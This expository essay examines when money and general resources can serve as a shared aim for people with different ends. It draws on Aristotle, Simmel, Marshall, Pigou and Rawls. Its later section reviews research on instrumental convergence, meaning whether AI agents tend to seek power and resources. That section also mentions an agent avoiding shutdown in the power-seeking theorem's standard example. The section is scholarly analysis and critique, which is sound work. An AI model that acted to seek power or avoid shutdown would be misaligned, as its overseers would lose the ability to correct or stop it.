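# Why wealth and general resources are used as a shared objective for people with different ends

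## The claim and the terms it needs

People want different things from life, but nearly all of them need resources to get what they want, and many of those resources are the same. Money can pay for a pilgrimage or a motorcycle. Free time, legal rights and open options are somewhat similar in serving many different ends. Many philosophers and economists have concluded from this that someone acting for a group whose wants differ or are unknown may pursue such resources and let the members decide how to use them. A pension trustee reasons this way when seeking a good return without asking what the members will do in retirement, as does a finance minister who treats a rise in national income as good news for everybody. This reasoning often holds, but it also fails in fairly regular ways, which anyone choosing such an aim or judging an existing one can check for.

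Suppose that a trustee manages a fund of £300,000 for three cousins and must pay it out in ten years. Ada wants to sail round the world, Ben wants to found a village school, and Clara wants to join a religious community that holds no private property. Buying a boat would help only Ada, and buying a plot in the village would help only Ben. If the trustee instead tries to make the fund as large as she prudently can, she doesn't need to decide whether a voyage is worth more than a school, or even know that anyone wants either. This also gives the cousins much less to quarrel about. It is much less clear whether a larger fund would help Clara, since the community she wants to join holds no private property.

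### Ends, means and stand-ins

A *final end* is something a person wants for its own sake. Someone who swims because she likes being in the water has swimming as a final end, while her neighbour, who swims because his doctor told him to, does not. The distinction goes back at least to Aristotle, who observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that some pursuits serve others. The bridle-maker works for the rider and the rider for the general, and Aristotle asked whether there is some end that we want for itself and choose everything else to achieve. The same thing can be wanted as a final end or as a means. The economist Arthur Pigou opened *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) with the example of knowledge, which an inquirer may seek either for itself or for the good things it leads to.

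An *instrumental good* is something a person wants because it helps to get something else. For example, hardly anyone wants a bus ticket except for the ride. Aristotle put wealth in this category, and said it was not the good he was looking for because it is "merely useful and for the sake of something else". Yet he also listed wealth as the end of household management, much as health is the end of medicine. The two remarks are consistent because the proper goal of a job need not be anyone's goal in life, as with the trustee's job of enlarging the fund.

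Whether a thing is useful depends on who is using it and for what. Van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci (2022), in *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, develop this point from the work of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In their example, a person wants to open a parcel. A knife would work, but it is a poor instrument for someone who is uneasy with knives, and it may damage the contents. They add that people mostly judge usefulness from past experience, so these judgements may need revising when circumstances change. A claim that something is useful to everyone therefore covers many combinations of person and purpose, and it is false if the thing is not useful in any one of them.

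An *all-purpose means* is an instrumental good that helps with a very wide range of final ends. A gift card for a shoe shop is useful to people who want shoes, while the same sum in cash is useful to almost everyone. The sociologist Georg Simmel gave the fullest account of why money stands out among such means, and in *Philosophy of Money* (1900) he called it the purest form of the tool. An ordinary tool outlasts the job it was made for and may turn out to have uses that nobody foresaw. The more such uses it has, the less it is tied to any one of them. Simmel put money at the far end of this scale because it is tied to no particular purpose and so can serve any of them. He concluded that a sum of money is worth whatever its owner could buy with it, plus something extra for the freedom to choose among the alternatives. The owner can also choose when to spend it, whereas fish caught in summer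 must be eaten soon and furs are no use until winter. A trustee who bought Ada's boat today would give up that freedom, and Ada may lose interest in sailing over the next ten years.

A good is *fungible* if one unit will do as well as another and its owner can convert it into many other things. Any ten-pound note can replace any other, which is not true of wedding rings. A good can have many uses without being fungible. An hour of free time helps with almost anything, but Ada cannot give her spare hour to Ben or keep it until next year. Skill is also hard to convert. Simmel remarked that a worker can hardly ever transfer his skill from one trade to another, whereas someone with money to invest can nearly always move it, though perhaps at a loss.

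Thomas Hobbes looked beyond money to power, which he defined in *Leviathan* (1651) as a man's "present means to obtain some future apparent good". An apparent good is whatever looks good to the person pursuing it, so Hobbes could speak of people's power without first ranking their aims. Some powers are natural, such as strength or eloquence. Others are instrumental, and Hobbes listed riches first among these, followed by reputation, friends and good luck. He also gave a reason to look to means when he denied, in his chapter on manners, that there is any utmost aim or greatest good of the kind the older moral philosophers described. If he was right, the members of a group have no common end that someone acting for them could appeal to, but they all still need means.

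A *stand-in objective*, or proxy, is a quantity that someone pursues in place of what people ultimately want, because it is easier to agree on or to measure. A head teacher who sets out to raise exam marks is using marks as a stand-in for learning. A quantity can also serve as a measure without being an objective, and the economists who made money central to their subject first used it that way. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall imagined a man unsure whether to spend a few pence on a cigar, a cup of tea or a ride home. If he cannot decide, we may say that he expects equal pleasure from each, and the pence measure that pleasure. In *Principles of Economics* (first published in 1890), Marshall wrote that people seek money "as a means to all kinds of ends", spiritual as well as material, and that economics centres on it only because it is the one convenient way to measure motives on a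 large scale. He added that money measures how strongly a motive moves people, not how good the thing they seek is.

Marshall's pupil Pigou came closer to using money as an aim. He wanted results that statesmen could act on, and he confined his inquiry to the part of welfare that one can measure, directly or indirectly, with what he called the "measuring-rod of money". He named this part economic welfare. As Aldrich notes in *Good, Economic Welfare, and the National Dividend* (2023), Pigou held that welfare means the same thing as good, and that economic welfare is one component of it. Pigou thought this component had no sharp boundary, since how much of life one can bring under a money measure depends on how hard one is willing to strain.

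### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument for aiming at a shared resource comes out as follows.

1. Each person can use more of the resource for their own ends, and anyone who has no use for it may decline it.
2. Getting the resource does not itself damage those ends.
3. Each person can turn a unit of the resource into what they want, at rates comparable with everyone else's.
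4. Units add up across people, so that a larger total is a better result for the group.
5. The measure still tracks the ends once someone pursues it.

If all five hold, a person acting for the group may aim for the largest total of the resource without knowing or ranking the members' ends.

Not every case needs all five. Suppose the trust deed fixes equal shares, and the trustee is choosing between two equally safe investments, one that will bring the fund to £360,000 and one that will bring it to £330,000. Each cousin gets £120,000 under the first and £110,000 under the second. The first is at least as good for each cousin, so the trustee doesn't need to add up their gains or compare how much a pound benefits Ada with how much it benefits Ben. Now suppose the deed lets the shares differ, and a third plan would give Ada £250,000, Ben £100,000 and Clara £30,000. The total rises to £380,000,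 but Ben gets £20,000 less than under the first plan and Clara gets £90,000 less. To prefer the third plan because of its total, the trustee has to assume that Ada's gain makes up for the other two losses. Much of the trouble with using money as a group objective comes from this assumption, which a trustee with fixed shares can avoid.

**More is useful, or at least harmless.** Ada and Ben easily satisfy the first premise. Even if Ada already had her boat, she would want a reserve for storms and repairs. Hobbes thought that people generally seek more because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. The political philosopher John Rawls made a similar assumption in his list of "primary goods", the rights, opportunities and income that he supposed every rational person wants. Clara has no such use for a private reserve. The right to decline covers people like her, since an offer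 she can freely refuse leaves her no worse off. The premise is doubtful when refusal is impossible or burdensome, as when an inheritance brings duties with it, and when a person's end consists partly in having less.

**Getting the resource does no damage.** Ben's school would gain little from a larger fund if the trustee had enlarged it by investing in a mine that drained the village wells. Ada would gain little from her share if she had to spend ten years in a family firm to get it and was then too unwell to sail. Pigou treated this kind of damage as the serious objection to his own programme. He granted that economic welfare is a poor indicator of total welfare, but did not think this mattered, because a statesman wants to know what difference a policy will make. If the policy raises one part of welfare and leaves the others alone, total welfare rises by the same amount. But the policy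 may also lower another part and cancel the gain. Pigou's examples came largely from the way people earn their income. The industrial revolution changed more than output when it moved cottagers into factories, and a community intent on making people good instruments may fail to make them good men. The premise is therefore most doubtful where acquiring the resource takes up much of a person's life or uses up what they wanted it for.

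**People convert it at comparable rates.** *Conversion* is turning a resource into what one wants to do or be, and people differ in how well they can do it. Suppose Ben needs £90,000 to open his school and Ada needs £150,000 for her boat and provisions. If each has £100,000, Ben can open his school but Ada cannot make her voyage. Another £20,000 each would help her only if she could find the last £30,000 elsewhere. Clara wants a place in her community, which presumably no amount of money can buy. Simmel allowed for exceptions of this sort. Boycotts, cartels and refusals to sell on principle all remove the advantage of holding money, because the person with the money wants one particular thing and has no substitute for it.

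Some simple algebra shows how much the premise assumes. Let *m* be the money a person receives and *k* the amount that each pound does for that person's ends. The group's total achievement is then

*k*(Ada) × *m*(Ada) + *k*(Ben) × *m*(Ben) + *k*(Clara) × *m*(Clara).

If the three *k*s are equal, the sum is *k* times the total money, so raising the total money also raises total achievement. If they differ, the trustee can increase the total money and still reduce total achievement by moving money from someone who converts it well to someone who converts it badly. The sum also assumes that each person's *k* stays the same however much money they already have, and that a unit of progress towards a voyage can be compared with a unit of progress towards a school.

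**Units add up across people.** Doubts about the last of those assumptions are old. In Book 5 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle explained how money lets a builder trade with a shoemaker. If a house is worth five minae (a Greek unit of money) and a bed is worth one, then five beds exchange for a house. But he added that, strictly, things so different have no common measure, and that our needs supply a standard accurate enough for practical purposes. Peacock, in *Aristotle on justice in exchange*, reads him as holding that people made goods commensurable by stipulating a currency. On that reading, the five minae record an agreement about exchange and are not evidence that five beds would do as much good as a house.

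Marshall acknowledged that a shilling measures less satisfaction to a rich man than to a poor one, and that a clerk on £100 a year will walk to work through much heavier rain than a clerk on £300. Even two people with the same income may feel the same loss very differently. But he was confident that a £1 tax on each of a thousand people in Sheffield and a thousand in Leeds, all with about £100 a year, would cause about equal injury in the two towns, because personal peculiarities cancel out over large numbers. This is a reasonable defence of adding up money when a finance ministry compares similar towns. It is little help to a trustee with three beneficiaries, one of whom intends to own nothing, because three people are too few for such differences to cancel out.

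A government, unlike a trustee, has to consider what happens when everyone in a large group gets more money. Simmel discussed the claim that if every Englishman woke with twice as much money in his pocket, prices would double and no one would be better off. He thought this too simple, since prices never adjust evenly, but he agreed that extra money affects a whole economy chiefly by changing people's positions relative to one another. Ada can buy more rope and canvas with her extra £20,000 because the rest of the country did not receive the same amount.

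**The measure survives being pursued.** Marshall's man with the cigar did not know that an economist was watching, so he had no reason to act differently because of it. Once someone pursues a figure, though, it may change even if what it was meant to measure does not. If the trustee's fee depends on the reported value of the fund, she has a reason to buy assets that are easy to value generously and hard to sell when the ten years are up. What the beneficiaries want may change too. John Stuart Mill described how people who first want money for what it buys come to want it for itself. Ada, for example, might well leave her share invested a little longer after ten years of encouraging annual statements. Simmel observed more generally that having the means available can give someone a new purpose, as when a dynasty raises an army against foreigners and then uses it in domestic politics. The premise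 is therefore weakest where the pursuit lasts for years, rewards depend on the number, and nobody checks back with the people whose ends it was meant to serve.

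## Checking that everyone wants more of the resource

The best-known defence of the first premise, that each person can use more of the resource or is free to decline it, comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999). To find principles for governing a society's main institutions, Rawls asked what people would agree to if they didn't know who they were. In this imagined meeting, which he called the *original position*, a *veil of ignorance* hides from each person their class, their abilities and what they want from life. The rich cannot hold out for principles that suit them, because nobody knows whether they are rich.

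Someone behind the veil doesn't know what she wants, so she seems unable to tell which principles would serve her best, and Rawls asked whether people in this position could do more than guess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *John Rawls* explains that they are in effect trustees for people whose preferences and commitments they do not know. They cannot rely on a theory of what makes a life good, since people disagree deeply about such theories. They need something worth having whatever else they turn out to want, and Rawls's primary goods are meant to meet this need.

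Rawls's list of primary goods included rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and a sense of one's own worth. How much of one good to trade for another is a separate problem. The list also gave him a measure the public could check. Citizens are unlikely to agree on how to measure one another's happiness, but they can usually find out whether the law protects free speech or who has the lowest income.

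### The right to decline

Rawls's argument starts from the view, which he traced back to Aristotle, that people do well when they are more or less succeeding in a rational plan of life. Their plans differ, but nearly any plan takes some freedom, opportunity and money, and people with more of these can generally expect to carry out more of their plan. So someone who doesn't know her plan can still reasonably suppose that she would prefer a larger share, and this is enough for her to rank the principles she is choosing between.

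Rawls expected exceptions. Some people, on learning who they were, would find that for religious or other reasons they did not want more. He thought it rational to ask for a larger share anyway, because nobody has to accept it and nobody suffers from having greater liberty. Economists call the assumption behind this reply *free disposal*. Let *V*(*r*) be the most that a person can achieve of her own ends with an amount *r* of the resource. If she can give back any part at no cost, then whatever she could do with *r* she can also do with *r* + *x*, simply by giving back *x*. Hence

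*V*(*r* + *x*) ≥ *V*(*r*).

This shows only that the larger share does her no harm. Rawls needs the veil to derive a preference for more. A person behind it may turn out to be like Ada, who gains from a larger share, or like Clara, who loses nothing by it. Since the larger share is better in some cases and no worse in the others, choosing it is sensible however likely each case is. This suits Rawls's argument, which, as Pettit (1974) points out in *A Theory of Justice?*, treats the original position as one where people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes. If Clara lost something by declining, people behind the veil would have to weigh her loss against Ada's gain, and would then want to know how many people are like Clara.

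Suppose Clara's share of the trust is part-ownership of a rented-out house, and the community she hopes to join doesn't admit anyone who still owns property. She has to find a buyer, pay a lawyer and take responsibility for repairs in the meantime, so she enters the community eighteen months late and would have been better off receiving nothing.

The trustee can prevent this if the deed lets any cousin redirect a share by letter before it passes to them. Before relying on the right to decline, she should find out how long declining takes, who else has to agree, and whether the family would resent a cousin who declined.

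### Lives that a richer society makes harder

Clara can turn down her own share, but not anyone else's. Several early critics of Rawls had such cases in mind, and Piper summarises two of them in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Adina Schwartz argued in 1973 that if the people in the original position all prefer more wealth to less, they will help to create a society based on that preference. A person who then discovered she was a socialist would find that society unacceptable. Being allowed to stay poor in it would not help her much, since she objects to the way the whole society lives.

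Thomas Nagel argued in the same year that the idea of primary goods biases the choice towards individualist principles and against views on which a good life depends on how people live together. Money and legal freedom greatly help someone who wants to go her own way, but they are much less help to someone who believes that people can live well only in a close community with shared customs, because she needs her neighbours to keep the customs too. Behind the veil of ignorance, she may commit herself to arrangements that go against her deepest convictions.

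Michael Teitelman had already made a broader charge in 1972, that the argument is circular. He thought Rawls had built an individualist picture of human nature into his description of the people choosing, so it was no surprise that they chose liberal values. Pettit raised a related doubt about the list. Rawls had declined to argue for most of it because he thought the claims of these goods seemed evident enough. He did defend self-respect, which he defined as a sense that one's plan is worthwhile and confidence in being able to carry it out. Pettit thought this came naturally to people in Western democracies, but that people in a more tightly knit society might be unable to respect themselves unless they belonged to a group they believed in.

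Teitelman and Pettit questioned how Rawls arrived at his list, but a list can be right even if the argument for it is poor. Nagel's and Schwartz's objections are more serious for anyone who relies on free disposal. What a person can achieve depends on both her share *r* and the state of the society around her, *s*, which includes prices, customs and what other people do with their time. She can give back any of her share that she doesn't want, but she can't reverse a change in *s*. If a policy raises her share by *x* and also changes society from *s* to *s*′, then *V*(*r* + *x*, *s*′) may be lower than *V*(*r*, *s*), and she may be worse off whether or not she keeps the extra money.

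Suppose Clara has joined her community, whose twelve members rent an old farm for £12,000 a year and depend on neighbours' help at harvest time. The county adopts a plan for growth, and local incomes rise by a fifth. The landlord can now get £20,000 for the farm, and the neighbours have taken weekend jobs. Even if the members refused any rise in their own incomes, the rent would still go up. To cover the extra £8,000 a year, each of them must earn about £670 by taking the kind of paid work they joined the community to avoid, and the county's figures would record this as a rise in income for all twelve.

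An official could find the problem by asking what the members could still do if they turned down the extra money. If they have this problem, a long lease at the old rent would help them more than a cash grant to each member.

This shows that the right to decline one's own share cannot support the claim that nobody does worse in a richer society. The growth plan may still be just, since a poorer county would make other lives harder, perhaps including Ada's, and no arrangement suits every way of life equally well. Rawls also had to assume that people are not envious, or at least that they do not mind others having more when the differences are fair and not too great. Without that assumption, a rise in Ada's share could make Ben worse off even if his own share stayed the same.

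Piper notes that these critics all treat the people in the original position as the same people who later live in the society and can regret what they chose. Rawls insisted that the people in the original position are theoretical figures, so perhaps nobody is actually bound by a bad bargain she made. That answer is of little use to a trustee or a county council, because they act for real people.

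### Ends that need enough and no more

In *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, part of his book *The State* (1985, online at Econlib), Anthony de Jasay challenged Rawls to explain why anyone would want as much as possible of goods that are only tools. If a person either carries out a plan of life or fails to, he needs enough for the plan and has no use for more, just as a climber who wants to get up one particular mountain needs only one pair of boots. Rawls himself had written that someone choosing behind the veil of ignorance cares little, if at all, for what she might gain above a guaranteed minimum. De Jasay thought that if people still want more, it must be because they enjoy the goods, which would make the goods ends as well as means.

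That last step seems too quick. After her first voyage, Ada might want a second, then passage for a friend, without ever enjoying the money for its own sake. De Jasay acknowledged that Rawls saw a plan of life as a mosaic of smaller plans, which people can complete separately. He concluded that Rawls's theory makes sense only if people have an intense need for primary goods up to some level and a weaker wish for more beyond it. This probably describes most people fairly well, and Rawls can accept it. But the wish for more may eventually disappear. In discussing how much one generation should save for the next, Rawls wrote that great wealth is not necessary for a good society and beyond some point is more likely to be a hindrance.

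If Ada's £150,000 voyage and Ben's £90,000 school are all-or-nothing aims, raising each cousin's equal share of the trust from £110,000 to £120,000 advances neither aim, because Ben could already afford the school and Ada still can't afford the voyage.

The trustee still has a reason to prefer the larger fund if she does not know these figures. Suppose she knows only that a cousin's plan is equally likely to cost any amount between £80,000 and £160,000. A share of £110,000 would then cover the cost with probability 30/80, or 37.5 per cent, and a share of £120,000 with probability 40/80, or 50 per cent. So even when every end requires a fixed sum, more money is worth having, up to £160,000, if she does not know what the sum is.

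Once the trustee learns the figures, she can do better by asking Clara whether she would give Ada £40,000 of her £110,000 than by finding a better investment. If Clara agrees, Ada will have the £150,000 she needs. Ben already has more than he needs, so he and Ada can both carry out their plans on the poorer investment. On the richer one, without Clara's help, Ada would still be £30,000 short.

### From what people want to what citizens need

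Rawls first answered his critics in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975). He argued that wealth, in his sense, is legal command over things that people can exchange to meet their needs, so a church or a co-operative can have it as well as an individual. This reply helps with Clara's case, since her community might be glad of £120,000 towards buying the farm even though no member may own a share of it. The reply doesn't work for a community that also refuses to own anything in common.

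Rawls also answered that a just society owes different ways of life a fair chance to attract followers, but not success. He accepted much of what Nagel said about the effects of liberal institutions, but denied that those effects are unfair.

Rawls made a larger change in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982). He conceded that his book had left unclear whether primary goods depend only on facts about what people want or also on a moral view of what a person is. In the essay he took the second position, and he thanked Teitelman among others for helping him see the problem. He now described citizens as free and equal people with two capacities that matter above all: a sense of justice, and the ability to form, revise and act on a view of what is worth living for. For each good on the list, he gave a reason based on this description.

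| Primary good | What a citizen needs it for |
|---|---|
| Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience | Developing and using both capacities |
| Freedom of movement and choice of occupation | Pursuing ends, and changing them |
| Powers and offices of responsibility | Exercising the abilities that self-government calls on |
| Income and wealth | Achieving a wide range of ends, whatever they happen to be |
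| The social bases of self-respect | Having a lively sense of one's own worth and pursuing one's ends with confidence |

He added that one could not draw up the list by surveying people for shared ends and finding the means to them, because people might share few ends or none. He also dropped the suggestion that the goods must serve every end, and required only that they serve a wide enough range of worthwhile lives. He wrote that helping everyone advance their ends, whatever those are, is neither possible nor desirable, because some people might want to oppress others.

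The essay also expands on Rawls's 1975 idea that people are responsible for their ends. He imagined one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. The same income would satisfy the first person far more than the second. Rawls did not think this entitles the second person to more, because citizens can adjust their tastes over the years to the income they can reasonably expect. His argument is fairly convincing about wine but less so about Clara, who did not choose her vocation as one chooses a hobby and isn't asking for a larger share anyway. Rawls set aside people with special medical needs, and the economist Amartya Sen made that gap central to his criticism.

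In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls called his original account of primary goods a serious weakness. He had revised parts of the book in 1975 for a German translation, but the changes appeared in English only in 1999. In the first edition, he described primary goods as things that people all prefer to have more of. In the revised edition, he wrote instead that people normally need them to carry out their plans. He also cut a passage claiming that they are necessary means whatever one's ends may be. He admitted that the revision was incomplete, and two pages earlier he still describes these goods as things a rational person wants whatever else he wants.

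The new account answers many of the counterexamples. If Clara doesn't want money or a choice of occupation, this no longer counts against the list, because the list doesn't describe her wishes. She may one day lose her faith and want to leave, and she will then be glad of her legal rights and some income. But the revised argument works only for people who accept that citizens should be able to reconsider their ends and that society should protect this ability, whereas the original worked for anyone who wanted to achieve their ends, whatever they thought about freedom or equality. A person who thinks that unquestioning obedience is the highest life, and that the law should support it, has no reason within her own view to accept the list. Rawls acknowledged that citizens must at least implicitly accept his conception of the person for the scheme to work.

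Appealing to need also makes it harder to justify maximising the resource, because a need can usually be met, whereas people can prefer more of something without limit. If citizens need income to lead their lives as free and equal people, they should have enough of it, but it takes another argument to show that they should have as much as possible. Rawls had other arguments for raising the income of the worst-off group as far as fair institutions allow, but they concern fairness between citizens.

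He also limited the list to questions of justice about a society's main institutions, and said that whether it suits other cases is a separate question. A trustee or company board therefore cannot cite the revised theory as a reason for maximising money.

### What is left of the claim

Defenders of the first premise may be making one of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The strongest is that everyone wants more of the resource. Clara's case shows that this is false of money, and Rawls allowed for people like her when he mentioned religious exceptions. His later theory doesn't support the claim either, because it concerns what citizens need rather than what they want.

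A weaker claim is that everyone does at least as well with more of the resource. This is true of an individual's share if she can refuse the extra without penalty and nothing else about her situation changes. A trustee whose beneficiaries have fixed shares needs only this weaker claim, and she can make it true by making refusal easy. The claim is seldom true of a whole country or county, because the policies of ministers and councils change rents, customs and working hours even for people who want none of the extra income. Ministers and councils have to find out who these people are and what would protect them.

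The claim that most people want more is probably true of money in ordinary amounts. Rawls's arguments don't establish this, because it is a claim about particular people, and often the easiest way to test it is to ask them. A board can reasonably use the majority's preference as a default, but that doesn't entitle it to ignore the minority. Suppose an employer has £500,000 to spend on 500 staff, and 460 of them would like a £1,000 bonus while 40 would rather have a few more days at home. The employer can make the bonus the standard offer and let anyone exchange it for leave of the same cost. This gives the 40 what they prefer without taking anything from the 460.

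## Checking how far the claim depends on what the ends are

Most people probably want more money in ordinary amounts, and there are two possible explanations. One is that anybody with any ends has reason to gather resources, so money would appeal just as much to a being with none of our needs. The other is that money happens to suit what people want and the places they live. A trustee can rely on money without knowing anything about her beneficiaries if the first explanation is right, but she has to know something about their lives if the second is. Researchers have studied the question mainly for artificial agents, because nobody can assume that a machine's goals will resemble a person's, but most of their arguments concern means and ends in general.

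Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, distinguishes events that matter only to people with certain goals from events that matter to people with almost any goal. If every pebble on a planet turned to glass, the planet's pebble collectors would be devastated and nobody else would much mind. If a meteor hit the planet, everyone there would suffer, because people who die can't pursue their goals, whether or not those involve pebbles. Finding $100 in cash helps a little with almost any goal, whereas a non-transferable $100 voucher for a computer-games shop helps only with some.

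The contrast depends partly on what other people will accept in trade. If the holder could sell the voucher for $80, it would be worth nearly as much as cash even to someone with no interest in games. Dollars are also useless on an island where nobody accepts them.

### One town or three

Suppose a traveller at a railway junction can take the northern line to one town, Aldby, or the southern line to any one of three others. A ticket clerk who knows nothing about her tastes treats every ranking of the four towns as equally likely. Aldby comes first in 6 of the 24 rankings. In the other 18, her favourite town is on the southern line, so the clerk should assign a probability of 18/24, or 3/4, to that line being better for her.

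This figure describes the clerk's ignorance more than it describes the traveller. If he notices that she is carrying an Aldby library book, he may think there is a nine in ten chance that she wants to go to Aldby. The northern line is then the better bet, although it still leads to only one town.

The argument also assumes that the southern line costs her nothing extra. Rankings can't show how much a cost matters, because they don't record how strongly she prefers one town to another. So suppose instead that each town is worth some amount between 0 and 1 to her, with all amounts equally likely and each town's worth independent of the others'. Let the southern line cost an extra *c* on the same scale. The best southern town is worth *m* with probability density 3*m*², and Aldby is worth less than *m* − *c* with probability *m* − *c*. Multiplying these and integrating over *m* from *c* to 1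 gives the probability that the southern line is better:

3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4.

With no cost, this is 3/4 again. It falls to about 65 per cent with a cost of 0.1 and to about 50 per cent with a cost of 0.25. An extra cost equal to a quarter of the range of values therefore cancels the advantage of choosing from three towns instead of one.

The three southern towns also have to differ in ways she cares about. If they are neighbouring suburbs that she would find equally good, she is choosing between Aldby and the suburbs, and the probability falls to 1/2. The clerk would also get 1/2 if he counted Aldby's three hotels as three separate destinations. The number of outcomes depends on how finely someone divides them, and the traveller's own interests are the only sensible guide to that.

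### From Bostrom's thesis to a theorem

The best-known statement of the general claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The superintelligent will* (2012). He argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so we can't infer an artificial agent's goals from its intelligence. But his *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve their final ones. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire more and more physical resources.

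Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of this idea as a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and a *reward function* assigns each state a number for how good it is by the agent's standards. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure a state's power by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average of a single random draw. A state from which the agent can stay put or move for good to one other state has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If each further option adds one more draw, the tenth option adds less than 1/100, so even in this simple model extra options soon add little power.

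In the theorem, an agent can go left or right. Suppose that the possibilities on the right include a copy of everything on the left, made up of different states, and that the agent can reach the left set only by going left and the copy only by going right. Then, whatever reward function we start with, at least as many ways of reshuffling its rewards among the states favour going right as favour going left.

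The junction shows how the proof works. Swapping Aldby with one southern town, say Bexley, in any of the six rankings that put Aldby first gives a ranking that puts Bexley first. So every ranking that favours the northern line has a partner that favours the southern line. The twelve rankings that put one of the other two southern towns first also favour the southern line, and they have no such partner.

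Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting reshufflings treats them as equally likely, although some may be likelier in practice, for instance because designers usually try to give their systems good goals. Their theorem is also about keeping options open, and they only conjecture that agents who care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources. They add that the position with more power is sometimes a detour for most goals, because their measure of power is an average. Suppose a tool lowers its owner's achievement by 1 unit whatever the owner's end, but also adds 20 units for one end in ten. The average gain is 1 unit, but owners with the other nine ends in ten would achieve more without the tool.

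The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about how an actual agent will behave by reshuffling its goals. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of reshufflings that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

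Thorstad also objects to counting states. In the theorem's standard example, an agent avoids being shut down because shutdown is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could keep agents out of trouble by offering them a Dreamland. She could instead reasonably reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike, but then the number of states would no longer determine which option is favoured. Similarly, hardly anyone would prefer a voucher for a shop that stocks forty colours of the same pen to one for a shop that stocks bread, medicine and boots, even though the first shop offers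 more items.

### Useful, and worth the trouble

Even if something would help with most ends, most agents may not try to get it. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), points out that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. Saying that a very capable agent could gather them with little sacrifice already assumes something about its desires, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants.

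Thorstad separates these two claims from a third, that agents would pursue a resource to an extreme degree. Money is useful for many of his goals, and like most people he sometimes pursues it. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Establishing the third claim takes a further argument about how little the agents care for anything else. Similarly, a trustee who knows that all three cousins could use more money doesn't yet know whether they would want her to earn it by evicting tenants.

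Even the claim that something is useful depends on what "useful" means. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. On one kind of account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the agent more likely to achieve it. By that standard, whether a slightly larger share promotes Ada's voyage depends on her chance of finding the rest of the money.

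Gallow then tests Bostrom's list by imagining an agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random over all the ways the world could turn out. No outcome is more likely than another to suit her, and learning how well one suits her tells us nothing about the rest. In any one-off choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer either, even if the choice is between picking up a bag of gold and leaving it, as long as no later choice lets her spend the gold. With three or more acts, if her desires follow a bell curve, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance, because an act with many possible results averages the good ones with the bad. Gallow sees no reason to think gathering resources generally leaves less to chance.

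In a series of choices, Sia does favour keeping later choices open. Suppose she sees a different prize on each of five days and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a 1/5 chance of being her favourite, so, other things being equal, she will probably wait. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping her present desires, although Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires her to keep them. Gallow finds no bias towards the other means on the list, including resources.

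Having more later choices is different from having more resources, or even from staying alive. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she gets the same choice again. If she settles on a whole plan at the start and her desires are random, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because nearly all the possible plans begin with playing.

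Gallow also lets Sia care about how she reaches an outcome. A voyage after ten years in the family firm is then a different outcome from a voyage without those years, and she may strongly prefer one to the other. This seems right for people, who have to live through the years they spend earning. The rest of the case against resources is less conclusive, because a resource is useful mainly in later choices, and Gallow's examples of later choices include nothing Sia could save up and spend.

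### Different senses of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney takes Gallow's argument to show that the thesis lacks support, not that it is false, and tries to supply some of that support. In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, which are assignments of probabilities to outcomes. There are several ways to define "wider" precisely, and each gives a different prediction about a random agent, meaning one that prefers some outcomes to others and whose ends are equally likely to favour any outcome.

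| How position A gives more power than position B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers everything B offers and something more | Is more likely to choose A |
| A allows an improvement in every direction on anything B offers | Is practically certain to choose A |
| A offers a copy of everything B offers, with different outcomes in the same roles, and something more | Is at least as likely to choose A |
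| A offers such a copy and allows an improvement on it in every direction | Is more likely to choose A, but not certain to |

Cash has more power than a voucher in the first sense if the voucher's shop also takes cash. A café with five dishes has more power in the third sense than a café with three dishes that the first doesn't serve, although someone whose favourite is among those three should go to the smaller café.

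Tarsney places money, energy and computing power under the second sense, where the prediction is strongest, but warns that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that such generic resources help with every end. For that to be true in Clara's case, the extra money would have to improve her chance of entering the community as well as her chance of getting everything else she might want. Real choices also seldom meet the first two conditions, because getting one option usually means giving up another. For example, someone who works overtime for an evening earns money but can't spend that evening on anything else.

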